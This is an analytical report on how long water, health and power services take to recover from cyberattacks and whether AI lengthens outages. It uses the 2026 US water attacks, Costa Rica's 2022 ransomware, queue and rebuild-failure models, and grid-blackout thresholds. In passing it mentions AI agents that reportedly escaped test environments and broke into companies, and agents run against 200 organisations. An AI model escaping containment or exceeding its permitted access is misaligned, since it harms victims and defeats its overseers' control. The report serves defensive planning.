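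The example also assumes that the crews go first to the six towns without water. If nobody knew which towns could cope, and those six happened to be last on the list, they would wait an average of 11.7 days. Someone therefore has to find out quickly which of the 30 towns can run their water systems by hand.

The table compares these cases with two others, one in which the region has twice as many crews and one in which two of its five crews are busy with storm damage.

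| Case | Average wait for service | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 5 crews | 2 days | 2 days |
| 30 sites, 5 crews | 7 days | 12 days |
| 30 sites, 10 crews | 4 days | 6 days |
| 30 sites, 3 crews free | 11 days | 20 days |
| 30 sites, 5 crews, 24 sites run by hand | 2.3 days for the other six | 4 days |

Doubling the crews helps, but much less than being able to run most of the plants by hand. Extra crews might come from neighbouring regions, if those regions are not under attack too.

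How long towns wait for a crew also depends on how close together the attacks come. Five crews can restore an average of two and a half sites a day. If the same 30 attacks came at two a day for 15 days, four crews would be busy at any one time and no town would have to wait.

Investigators, like repair crews, can be scarce. According to Constantin, the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, had to support 337 of the victims, and rated 80 of the incidents as nationally significant. More than 200 of the incidents it managed in the year to May 2026 affected critical infrastructure or its suppliers, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026).

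The 337 supported cases come to a little less than one a day. If each took two weeks, for illustration, the team would have about 13 open at once. A 50% increase in cases, spread over the year, would raise that to about 19. The team could hire in advance for that increase, but not in time for 30 new cases in one morning.

### The American water attacks of July 2026

The July 2026 attacks on American water utilities are the closest real case to this example, because attackers struck many small operators within days. CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 water-sector systems that month, with victims in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota. Robert M. Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that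 he could not recall so many simultaneous targets "with operational impact".

The number of utilities may be well below 100. SecureWorld's headline refers to utilities, but CISA's sentence, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), refers to "systems", and one city can have many. Officials in Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026).

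The best-documented recovery was in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people. Workers there found that a pump had stopped, took the treatment plant offline and asked residents to save water. McLaughlin reports that the workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. ASIS International, citing CBS News, reports that it took 90 minutes and that the workers restored a backup. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days.

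Braham needed only a small part of that buffer. In the invented queue, two days of storage would have been enough for the first five towns, but the average town would have gone without water for five days.

Other places also kept operating. Plymouth ran its equipment by hand until it had dealt with the breach, and Michigan officials said that all nine systems attacked there were operating safely. But *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dated 30 July, records loss of pressure and flooding at some utilities. Loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes, and some places told residents to boil their water. The agencies found that the extent of the disruption depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation.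 By late August, CISA reported that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

These outcomes are much closer to the case where 24 of the 30 towns operate by hand than to the one where all 30 wait for a crew. Neither the federal notices nor the news reports describe a town that had to wait its turn for a repair crew.

That is only weak evidence that there was none, because the first federal notices came out within days of the attacks and small towns seldom publish how they rebuilt their controls. On 30 July CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to "sustained manual operations", so some utilities could not return to normal straight away, and a wait for a contractor may have been one reason. The FBI and EPA also noted that outside suppliers had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. Towns that use the same supplier would also have to share its engineers.

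Utilities attacked at the same time seem more likely to wait for investigators than for people who can restart a pump. State officials across the country told McLaughlin that water utilities lack the money and expertise to search their systems for intruders without help, and the federal government had cut the cybersecurity workforce that might have helped them. WaterISAC could brief its members quickly, but it has only about 400, and the country has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. A shortage of investigators would delay full recovery but would not interrupt water service.

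Nobody has established that the attackers used AI. The July notices from CISA, the FBI and the EPA do not mention it. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, linked the AI-generated script in the August advisory to the water attacks because both involved the same kind of device. But the July notices and the August advisory name controllers from different manufacturers. The US government blamed Iran for the water attacks, according to CyberScoop, but the August advisory does not mention Iran.

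AI may have given the attackers almost no help, even though they attacked more than 100 systems in one month. SecureWorld found no new technique in CISA's description of the attacks, which exploited weaknesses that security specialists had known about for years. Experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs, and the July attacks probably required little expertise.

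## Does AI make intruders harder to remove or more likely to return?

After an attack, a city such as Plymouth, Minnesota, has to decide that the intruder has gone before it can stop running its water equipment by hand. If it is wrong, it may have to repeat the repair. AI could lengthen recovery by making such mistakes more likely. So far there is good evidence that AI speeds up break-ins, but hardly any that it makes intruders harder to remove.

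### Why doubt takes time

A computer can work normally while an intruder still controls it, so a compromise is harder to see than a broken pump. According to Chiu, responders to a ransomware attack often do not know when the attacker first got in, which passwords the attacker stole, whether the attacker reached the backups, or whether restored machines will reinfect clean ones. Each gap adds work. For example, staff who cannot date the break-in have to use an older backup and re-enter more lost data, and staff who do not know which passwords were stolen have to change them all.

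*Bending the Curve* (Flowerday, Lipskiy and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as clean once staff have isolated it and either rebuilt it or restored it from a known-good backup. They must also remove whatever gave the intruder continued access, check that it is gone and change the affected passwords. The system must then meet set criteria before it reconnects, and show no recurrence while staff monitor it more closely than usual. Extra people can speed up most of this work, but they can't speed up the monitoring.

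Chiu suggests that operators keep a file of evidence for each restart, recording where the restored data came from, who can log in, how staff checked the connection to the machinery and what risks remain. Chiu calls this "proof-of-recovery", though it is not a mathematical proof. A plant manager can use the file to show a safety officer why a restart is reasonable.

Doubt delays recovery even when it is unfounded. Colonial Pipeline, for example, spent days checking backups that turned out to be good. An operator that believes AI has made intruders harder to find may therefore check for longer and recover later, even if that belief is wrong.

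### Costa Rica's health service

From April 2022 ransomware hit Costa Rica's public bodies, starting with the finance ministry. The Russian group Conti claimed responsibility and demanded $20 million, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE). On 31 May, weeks after the president declared a state of emergency, ransomware from another group, Hive, struck the national health service, the Caja Costarricense de Seguro Social (CCSS). Hive reportedly wanted $5 million, and the government refused to pay.

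It is unclear whether this was a return or a new break-in. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that ransomware experts suspected that the same criminals were behind both attacks and that Hive was helping Conti rebrand and evade sanctions. MITRE (2022) summarised a Gov Info Security article reporting that the April attacks had also affected the health service. But none of these accounts establishes that the attackers still had access from April.

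The health service began installing Spanish protective software on its computers after the first attacks but had not finished by the end of May. Leandro Ulloa (2023), a doctor in the service, found in *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social, acciones realizadas* that every infected computer at one hospital either lacked the software or had an out-of-date version. These computers had either been on when the attack began or joined the network afterwards. The study does not show how many uninfected computers also lacked the software, so it is hard to tell how much difference the software made.

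Early estimates of the damage were far too low. On the day of the attack, the service's president, Álvaro Ramos, said that 30 of its 1,500 servers were affected, QCostaRica reported. Leandro Ulloa later counted 847 of 996 servers and 9,600 of 39,650 other devices. Either the damage was still spreading that day or its full extent was not yet visible. If staff had rebuilt those 30 servers and put them straight back on the network, they would have connected them to hundreds of damaged ones.

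Ciudad Neily, the hospital in the study, serves about 50,000 people and lost nine of its ten servers. In June, staff listed every device, separated the infected from the clean and wiped the infected ones. They reset everyone's passwords in July, and in August the health service certified the hospital's computers, which it had to do before the main systems could return. Electronic patient records came back in the emergency department on 20 August, 81 days after the attack, and on the wards four days later. Until then staff kept notes on paper, and for the first weeks they processed laboratory tests by hand. The attack destroyed the pharmacy's stock data, so its system came back without it.

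Leandro Ulloa describes no reinfection during those months, so the careful rebuild may have worked, but it was slow. According to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*, a Costa Rican presentation, the health service's systems were shut down for about two months, which delayed care and surgery. The presentation also describes help from Spain, the United States and Israel in analysing the attacks and rebuilding.

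### A second attack during recovery, or months later

A second attack during recovery destroys work in progress and extends the same outage, while one that comes months later causes a separate outage. Costa Rica's health service is closer to the second case. Its records were in use until 31 May, so it suffered a new outage while other parts of the government were still dealing with the first attacks.

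The best official evidence of attacks during recovery is the FBI's *Two or More Ransomware Variants Impacting the Same Victims* (2023), which describes a trend of criminals using two kinds of ransomware against one victim within ten days, and in most cases within 48 hours. It does not give the number of victims. Few organisations can rebuild much in 48 hours, so most of these second attacks probably added to the damage instead of undoing repairs. Curtis Fechner of the security firm Optiv told IT Brew (2024) that victims in a hurry to earn revenue again often do not fix the weakness that let the attackers in, so somebody else can exploit it.

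Surveys of ransomware victims suggest that repeat attacks are common, but estimates differ. ITdaily's *Nearly one in three organizations faces a ransomware attack again* reports that 31% of victims in a 2025 survey for the security company Barracuda had suffered more than one attack in a year. The survey covered 2,000 IT and security managers in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific (AlbanyCEO, *One in Three Ransomware Victims Hit Multiple Times as Security Gaps Persist*, 2025). Claims Journal (2024) reports a figure of 74% from a survey by Semperis, another security company, with many of the attacks coming within a week of each other.

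Victims who pay a ransom seem to do even worse. In CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey*, 83% of those who paid were attacked again. An older survey by the security company Cybereason, described in ITPro's *Four in five ransomware victims suffer repeat attacks*, found a similar rate, and the same criminals were behind 46% of the repeat attacks. These figures don't show that paying causes another attack, because ransomware had hit 78% of all CrowdStrike's respondents in the past year, so most of those who paid might have been attacked again anyway. A survey by Proofpoint, covered in TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*, found that 37% faced repeat extortion after paying, though a new demand can come without a new outage.

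Counting known cases gives a much lower figure. Orange Cyberdefense's *Cyber Extortion victims grow by a record 77%* (2024) reports more than 200 repeat victims among the 11,244 the company had recorded since 2020, or about 2%. Some of the repeats may not be new attacks because, as Techzine explains, criminals sometimes publish the same stolen data again years later. Orange also thought the true number of victims was 50% to 60% higher than it could observe, and companies that pay quickly may never appear on the websites where criminals name their victims.

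The surveys have other problems besides being funded by security companies. Managers who have had a bad year may be more willing to answer, and "attack" can cover a wide range of incidents. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year, 41% had stopped the attack before it locked any data. A company can therefore be a repeat victim without ever losing a service. The biggest gap for measuring recovery is that none of these figures measures how often a second attack forced an operator to rebuild again.

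### What a failed rebuild costs

Suppose that a rebuild takes 10 days and has a probability p of failing, which means that the intruder is still inside or gets back in, and staff have to start again. The next attempt can also fail, so the expected time is

10 + 10p + 10p² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − p) days.

| Chance that a rebuild fails | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 days |
| 0.3 | 14.3 days |
| 0.5 | 20 days |

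Careful checking makes each attempt longer but less likely to fail. If three days of checks cut p from 0.3 to 0.05, each attempt takes 13 days and the expected time is

13 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 13.7 days,

which is slightly less than the 14.3 days without checks.

Average recovery times are similar with and without the checks, but a very long recovery is less likely with them. Without the checks, there is a 30% chance that recovery takes at least 20 days and a 9% chance that it takes at least 30. With them, there is a 95% chance of finishing in 13 days and a 5% chance of needing 26 or more. A hospital that can cope with paper records for two weeks should much prefer the checks. When failure is already unlikely, though, the checks lengthen recovery on average. If p is 0.1 without them, skipping them gives an expected recovery time of 11.1 days. In this example, checks that bring p down to 0.05 save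 time on average only if p would otherwise be above about 0.27.

The formula assumes that staff discover the failure only at the end, repeat all the work and are just as likely to fail the next time. In practice, staff can usually keep some of the work and know more about the intruder after a failure, so a failure may add less time than a full rebuild. But if service has already returned, a failed rebuild can interrupt it again when customers have used up their buffers.

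### When an intruder spreads faster than staff can clean up

A rebuild is more likely to fail if the intruder takes over machines faster than staff can isolate them. Flowerday and colleagues describe this with the reproduction number from epidemiology, the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak grows when the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Protecting some machines lowers the number roughly in proportion. If each compromised machine would lead to three more on an unprotected network, protecting 60% of the machines reduces the number to 1.2, and protecting 70% reduces it to 0.9.

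Intruders are also harder to remove when they spread faster. Suppose that 40 machines are compromised and that the attacker uses each one to compromise another every five hours until staff isolate it. If staff isolate each machine after four hours, the reproduction number is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the third round has about 20 new cases. If AI halves the attacker's time to two and a half hours, the reproduction number rises to 1.6 and the third round has about 164 new cases. Staff would then have to isolate each machine in less than two and a half hours for the outbreak to shrink.

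Responders can estimate the reproduction number during an attack by comparing new cases in successive periods. For example, if eight new cases in one hour are followed by 12 in the next, the reproduction number is 1.5. Flowerday and colleagues advise cutting more connections if it stays above 1 for two periods in a row. If restored systems show signs of reinfection, they advise staff to stop restoring and recheck the identity system and the clean area used for rebuilding.

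Flowerday and colleagues have tested these ideas very little. They applied the framework to past incidents, including WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM and Caesars, using public accounts and rough measures such as "days" or "months". The worked examples use invented numbers. The simple formula also treats every machine as equally connected, although one compromised identity system can matter more than hundreds of laptops. They leave modelling reinfection to future work, so the paper helps explain why p might rise but does not estimate it.

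### Has AI changed the odds?

To show that AI raises p, incident reports would have to record how many rebuilds failed and whether the attackers had used AI. Public accounts seldom record either, but they do record how fast attackers move. Mandiant's 2026 report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes how quickly one criminal group can pass its access to another.

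Mandiant attributes the three-day rise in the median time to discovery largely to spies and undercover North Korean IT workers, so the rise may not mean that intruders have become better at hiding. Kutscher explains that these intruders aim to stay as long as possible, while criminals aim for quick damage. Criminals who shut down a service for money are therefore not usually the hardest intruders to remove. This is less reassuring about hostile states, which may want both to stay hidden and to cause an outage later.

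Official assessments also focus mainly on speed and reach. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that attackers can use flaws found by AI to exploit systems "at a greater speed and scale than before". Britain's NCSC expects AI tools to give more states and criminals the ability to break in. Neither warns that intruders will stay longer. But a larger number of capable attackers could still raise p for an operator that restarts without fixing the original weakness, because more of them could exploit it before staff fix it.

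Better evidence may come from AI's ability to work alone for long periods, since staying inside a network while defenders try to clean it is a long task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Two later models exceeded that trend. But the tests use a set of narrow tasks, so they are only a partial guide to what happens in a network whose staff are actively removing an intruder.

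Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy wrote in POWER that operators now face "minutes to exploit, months to recover". He pointed to AI agents that had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into several companies. These incidents are strong evidence that exploitation can take minutes, but he gave no data to show that AI had affected recovery times. Recoveries already took months before attackers had much help from AI, as in Ireland in 2021 and Costa Rica in 2022.

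Surveys have not found recovery getting slower either. In the Sophos survey, 55% of victims said they had fully recovered within a week and 83% within a month, and 3% took more than three months. The average was three weeks, the same as in the previous year's survey and down from five weeks in 2024. If AI had greatly increased the number of failed rebuilds, that average should have started to rise.

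The Sophos survey is not strong evidence against an effect, however. Sophos collected the answers between January and March 2026, before this year's most capable models came out. The sample covers organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so it leaves out most small water utilities, and the victims who stopped an attack early bring the average down. Defenders were also improving, which could have hidden some effect of more capable attackers. Among organisations whose data was locked, the share that restored it from backups rose from 54% to 66% in a year.

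### Rebuilding out of the intruder's reach

There is good reason to think AI will have only a limited effect on p. If staff wipe a machine, rebuild it on a separate network from a known-good copy and give it new passwords, an intruder on the old network cannot reach it, however skilled they are. Keeping the intruder out then depends on whether the copy was clean, whether staff changed every password that mattered and whether they fixed the original weakness before reconnecting, all of which depend mainly on the defenders.

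If AI raises the chance that a hasty 10-day rebuild fails from 0.3 to 0.5, the formula gives an increase in expected time from 14.3 days to 20. If AI raises the chance that a careful 13-day rebuild fails from 0.05 to 0.1, the expected time rises only from 13.7 days to 14.4. These numbers are invented, but for any values in this range, AI would delay operators who rush the rebuild much more than those who are careful.

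Not every operator can rebuild this way. A third of the organisations in the Sophos survey whose data was locked did not restore it from backups, and some of them may have had no usable copy. Other operators may have only an old one, since intruders in Mandiant's espionage cases stayed for a median of about four months. Every rebuilt system also has to reconnect eventually. If AI lets attackers find a newly connected machine sooner, the operator has less time to correct a mistake, so the last check before reconnection matters more.

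## How much longer could a large outage become?

A mistake made before reconnection usually harms one operator's customers, but a blackout across a large part of a country would harm tens of millions of people at once. No cyberattack has yet caused one. Estimates of how long such a blackout could last range from under a week to many weeks, largely because analysts disagree about what the people restoring the power could do.

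### A $100 billion blackout

To cost the United States $100 billion, an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, according to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026). Matthew van der Merwe wrote the report for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. The blackout would affect nearly a third of Americans and last about nine times as long as Spain took to restore 99.95% of demand in April 2025. The implied cost is

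$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) = about $143 per person per day.

The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada is one check on this rate. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) reports that it cut off 50 million people for at least 29 hours and cost less than $10 billion. That is at most $166 per person per day, or perhaps $300 at today's prices. More recently, the security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle estimated that an attack affecting 100,000 customers could cost nearly $39 million a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. The United States has about two people per electricity customer (a household or business), so this comes to a little under $200 per person per day. Dragos sells protection against such attacks and may have reason to estimate high, but GovAI's rate still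 looks plausible and possibly a bit low. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal isn't a useful check, because the early cost estimates that Johansmeyer cites range from tens of millions of euros to €4.5 billion.

The rate is an average, and a day late in the week probably costs more than the first one. Bloomberg's *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think* (2026) describes an analysis by RMI, a clean-energy non-profit, which found that losses compound while the power stays off. Food and medicine spoil, for example, and transport problems spread well beyond the blackout area. If the daily cost per person started at $53 and rose by $30 each day, the first week would still average $143 a day and total about $100 billion for 100 million people. But a second week would cost about $247 billion, compared with another $100 billion at a flat rate.

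GovAI also estimates that this blackout would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar ratio. Johansmeyer counts 230,000 people without power for between one and six hours. Even if all of them had waited six hours, the loss would have been 57,500 person-days, and the 700 million in GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times that. Other accounts count customers instead of people, and with two or three people per customer the multiple falls to about 5,000. The 2003 blackout came to about 60 million person-days, so GovAI's scenario is about 12 times as large.

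### Why GovAI prefers a lower threshold

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make such an attack possible. The limit appears to be the ability to coordinate many kinds of expertise across dozens to hundreds of targets, and AI may already be weakening it. In October 2026, after GovAI's report, a small team sent AI agents against more than 200 organisations in an espionage campaign. But espionage, unlike such an attack, does not require acting against every target at the same moment.

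Changes to the grid also affect how much coordination an attacker needs. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, said the expanding grid gives adversaries more to attack (McDonnell 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, argues that spreading power generation, batteries and controls over many sites also helps defenders, because an attacker must disrupt more of them to cause a blackout. Both can be right, because small outages may become easier to cause while very large ones become harder. The advantage to defenders depends on whether the sites keep working when they lose contact with the centre, as the Polish wind and solar farms did in December 2025.

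The choice of scenario matters because AI developers and governments use capability thresholds, levels of AI skill at which they would add safeguards. GovAI concluded that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that could help unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so grid attacks would be a poor early warning. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. It is unclear how making it easier for them would affect the risk, since outside an active conflict they have good reason to fear retaliation or escalation.

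An attack costing $10 billion appears qualitatively easier, and GovAI thinks it may make a more useful threshold. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is 70 million person-days, slightly more than the 2003 blackout. That could be 100 million people without power for 17 hours or 10 million for a week. Both outages cost the same at this flat rate, but the week-long one is much worse for those affected because most of their buffers would run out. A threshold based only on cost would therefore leave out much of what matters to recovery planners.

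GovAI's argument about states is weaker in wartime, as its own wording allows. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes strong evidence that China has gained access to American infrastructure, including energy systems, without causing outages. CSIS takes this as a sign that China is interested in disrupting that infrastructure during a future conflict. The United States reportedly switched off power in Venezuela by cyberattack in January 2026, during its operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. That outage was brief, so it is better evidence that states are willing to attack a grid than that they can keep one down.

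Fear of retaliation also does not prevent accidents. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, agreed on Axios' *The Big One* that states know the United States would respond to an attack and might not limit its response to cyberspace. But he said a state already inside systems vital to food or water could cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent.

### Could attacks outpace repairs?

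In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, a paper written for a conference held by MIT and Harvard, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) expect AI to have a much larger effect than GovAI expects. They accept that past cyberattacks did mostly temporary damage, but they attribute this to human limits, such as how many operations a team can run at once, and argue that AI removes those limits. If attackers can cause new faults faster than engineers can repair old ones, the backlog grows and the damage becomes, in effect, permanent.

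They compare the speed of attack, Va, with the speed of recovery, Vr. If both count sites per day, the number of sites out of service after t days is roughly

(Va − Vr) × t,

as long as Va is larger. Suppose that repair crews restore 2.5 sites a day, as in the earlier queue, and attackers stop three. The backlog grows by half a site a day and reaches 15 after a month. A small increase in the speed of attack can therefore make a large difference if the crews were already near their limit.

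But the backlog keeps growing only if attackers keep finding sites they can stop. If the region has 60 sites and the crews fix the weakness at each one they restore, the attackers run out of sites after 20 days. The crews have repaired about 50 by then and need four more days for the rest. To keep the service down indefinitely, attackers would have to disable repaired sites again as easily as they did the first time. The argument by Bahrami and colleagues therefore depends on both a fast attack and a high rate of reinfection, and there is little evidence yet on how often either would happen during recovery from a real attack.

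Their table of attacks on Iran, which they attribute to Israel, includes one target that was hit twice, the country's petrol stations. An attack in October 2021 disabled about 80% of them, and another in December 2023 disabled about 70%. Iran had two years to protect the stations and evidently did not do enough. But the second attack caused a new outage rather than prolonging the first.

Bahrami and colleagues suggest measuring Va with AI benchmarks and Vr with data on how well infrastructure recovers. Va would be hard to measure this way, because a benchmark score gives the share of test tasks an AI system completes, not the number of sites it could stop in a day. They give no value for either speed in their example of an attack on a regional power grid, and acknowledge that such an attack "has never been tested at scale".

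They also acknowledge that AI helps defenders, but think attackers have the advantage for now, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect everything, and because compliance and purchasing rules slow the adoption of defensive tools. These are good reasons to expect more break-ins, but they have less to do with the repair, where engineers can choose to disconnect a site and run it by hand.

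### What the forecasts assume about defenders

Some of the most worrying forecasts assume that attackers can reach whatever the operator would use to recover. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that AI could help adversaries turn off the lights and perhaps disable backup systems too, to prevent a timely recovery. Attackers had this aim before they had much help from AI. Johansmeyer describes a failed attack on Ukraine's grid in April 2022 that included software meant to hinder restoration and could have cut off power to two million people. Ransomware groups have often destroyed the backups of ordinary companies, so the fear is reasonable for backups connected to the operator's network, but much less so for copies stored offline or for staff who know how to work the equipment by hand.

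Other forecasts depend on how cautious the responders would be. In Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026), the security policy expert Emerson Brooking said that recovery could be slow or impossible, and that responders would take more systems offline as a precaution. This is realistic, since Colonial Pipeline and the Irish health service both shut down systems that the attackers might never have reached. Part of a long outage would therefore be the responders' choice, and better information about which systems are clean would shorten that part.

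William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Skinner that after a successful breach of part of the grid, customers would be without power for "days or weeks" until it was fixed. Johansmeyer thinks even a week is unlikely. He reasons that hurricanes cause long blackouts because they wreck equipment, while damage from cyberattacks tends to be local and quicker to reverse. Hurricane Ida left more than a million Louisiana households without power in 2021, many of them for over a week. Johansmeyer also cites a study that found only 34 blackouts worldwide lasting more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015, most of them caused by natural disasters.

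His argument is strong for attacks like past ones, but weaker for one that damages equipment or leaves engineers unable to trust their controls. It also depends on unaffected regions sending aid, as they do after storms, and Stockton doubted they would after a cyberattack. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would probably hit a few specific targets or one industry, because attackers would not waste their best tools on everything. If so, some regions would be unaffected and could help, though an attack on one industry would tie up the people who know its equipment.

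Someone also has to coordinate the help. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* found that the US government needs to improve its handling of even smaller attacks, particularly central leadership and coordination between agencies. Repairing one service can be useless until another is repaired too. Skinner cites a 2018 study by the US advisory council NIAC, which noted that a hospital given priority for electricity may still be unable to work without water and sewerage. The council found that nobody understood well how long different services could operate without power.

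The number of people available to run a service by hand may also fall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a barrier between attackers and physical effects and a source of resilience during and after an attack. If utilities replace operators with AI, they could lose both, which would lengthen outages even if attackers didn't use AI.

Some alarming forecasts don't address how long an outage would last. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, that a mixture of attacks and outages could be the "new norm" for years. She was forecasting more outages, each of which could still be short. Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* compares the harm from AI that could attack infrastructure entirely on its own with that from nuclear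 weapons. A blackout would do comparable harm only if it lasted long enough for people to run out of water, heat and medical care, which depends on how quickly power is restored.

### How delays could add up

The earlier calculations for waiting and repeated work can be combined in an invented case. An operator needs 10 days to rebuild its systems, with a 0.1 chance that the rebuild fails and has to be repeated. By the repeated-rebuild formula, recovery takes 11.1 days on average. Now suppose that AI lets attackers hit many operators at once, so this one joins the queue for a repair crew and waits 5 days. Suppose also that the chance of failure rises to 0.3. The average becomes

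5 + 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 19.3 days,

which is 1.7 times as long.

When staff can run the service by hand for the first 10 days of recovery, customers lose service only for the days after that. If the averages represent typical durations, the service outage grows from 1.1 days to 9.3, more than eight times as long. Recovery takes 8.2 days longer with or without manual operation. But manual operation covered nearly all of the original recovery and covers none of the extra time, so customers go without service for every added day.

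The averages don't show how unevenly the harm is spread among operators. Before the change, nine in ten operators recover in 10 days and their customers never lose service, while the other one in ten has an outage of at least 10 days. After the change, every operator has an outage of at least 5 days, and three in ten have one of at least 15 days.

The next table starts from the 9.3-day outage and changes one input at a time.

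| Change | Average service outage |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 days |
| Wait for a crew halved, to 2.5 days | 6.8 days |
| Chance of failure halved, to 0.15 | 6.8 days |
| Manual operation doubled, to 20 days | 2.8 days |
| Rebuild time halved, to 5 days | 2.1 days |

How long one rebuild takes and how long staff can keep going by hand matter most here. The operator has more control over these than over the wait or the attackers' skill. A shorter rebuild also reduces the time lost to each failure.

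That ranking holds only near these values. If the chance of failure were 0.6, the average outage would be 20 days, and each further increase would add more days than the one before. The wait for crews could also be far longer than 5 days if hundreds of operators needed the same ones. At those extremes, the chance of failure and the wait, which are the two inputs AI is most likely to change, would matter more than the operator's own preparation.

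The case cannot show that AI will lengthen outages by any particular amount, because no data establish the waiting time or the chance that a rebuild fails. These inputs may also affect one another. An operator that has waited 5 days may hurry the rebuild and be more likely to fail. If it had to rejoin the queue after each failure, the average recovery would take 21.4 days instead of 19.3. Manual operation also seldom stops on a fixed day. Service gets worse as staff tire, so some customers would notice sooner.

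The result also can't be scaled up to GovAI's blackout, because most households have no substitute for electricity that would last 10 days, and engineers would have to restart the grid as well as repair it. For single operators, the missing numbers would be fairly easy to collect if incident reports recorded when the operator asked for help, when it arrived and how many times staff had to restart the rebuild.

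## Which investments shorten recovery?

In the combined case, halving the rebuild time or doubling the time staff could run the service by hand shortened the outage far more than halving the wait for a crew. An operator can work on both faster rebuilding and longer manual operation before an attack. The evidence comes from individual recoveries, surveys and exercises, not controlled trials, so it shows which delay a measure removes more reliably than how many days it saves.

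### Running the service by hand

Manual operation lets staff restore service before anyone has repaired the computers. Ukrainian engineers ended a blackout in six hours this way, and Braham, Minnesota, restarted its pump within a couple of hours. Alpena Township, Michigan, lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems on 27 July 2026 but kept both services running, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). The township later restored monitoring, though it was still unclear how the attackers had got in.

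Manual operation needs regular practice. Many of the people who had run Colonial's pipeline by hand had retired by 2021, and Parks found after a few questions that power plants' and refineries' plans for manual operation were inadequate. After the July attacks, the FBI and EPA advised utilities to practise running their equipment by hand and to test backups and standby systems routinely.

The cost is mostly labour. Staffing one site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Plymouth found compromised controllers at 16 sites, so staffing them all would have taken about 67 people. A town would have to send a few workers from site to site, so they would notice problems later. Nevada paid about $50 for each hour of overtime during its recovery, and staffing one site around the clock for three months at that rate would cost about $109,000. Drills cost far less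 because they take only a few shifts a year.

Manual operation still does little for services that consist of records, and nothing for a plant whose machinery is broken.

### Keeping clean copies out of reach

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which runs the country's cyber security centre, advises operators to keep offline, tested copies of everything they need to rebuild vital OT, including controller settings and firmware (the built-in software that makes a device work). With these copies, staff need not recreate settings from memory or wait for a supplier to find them. The Polish heat plant restarted its turbine after staff reloaded the controllers' programs from stored copies.

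Recovery time can also depend on who holds the copy of a utility's controller programs. Small utilities often leave these programs with an integrator, the contractor that set up their control system. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) advises each utility to store its own copy securely. If 30 towns rely on one integrator for their only copies, they may all have to wait for the same few engineers.

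*The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes* (Sophos, 2024) surveyed 2,974 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year and compared those with intact backups to those with compromised ones. Attackers had tried to reach the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded.

| | Backups intact | Backups compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recovered within a week | 46% | 26% |
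| Median recovery cost, excluding ransom | $375,000 | $3 million |

The gap is large, but some of it may come from other differences between the two groups. An organisation that protects its backups probably also has better plans and more skilled staff. Skilled attackers are more likely both to reach the backups and to do damage elsewhere.

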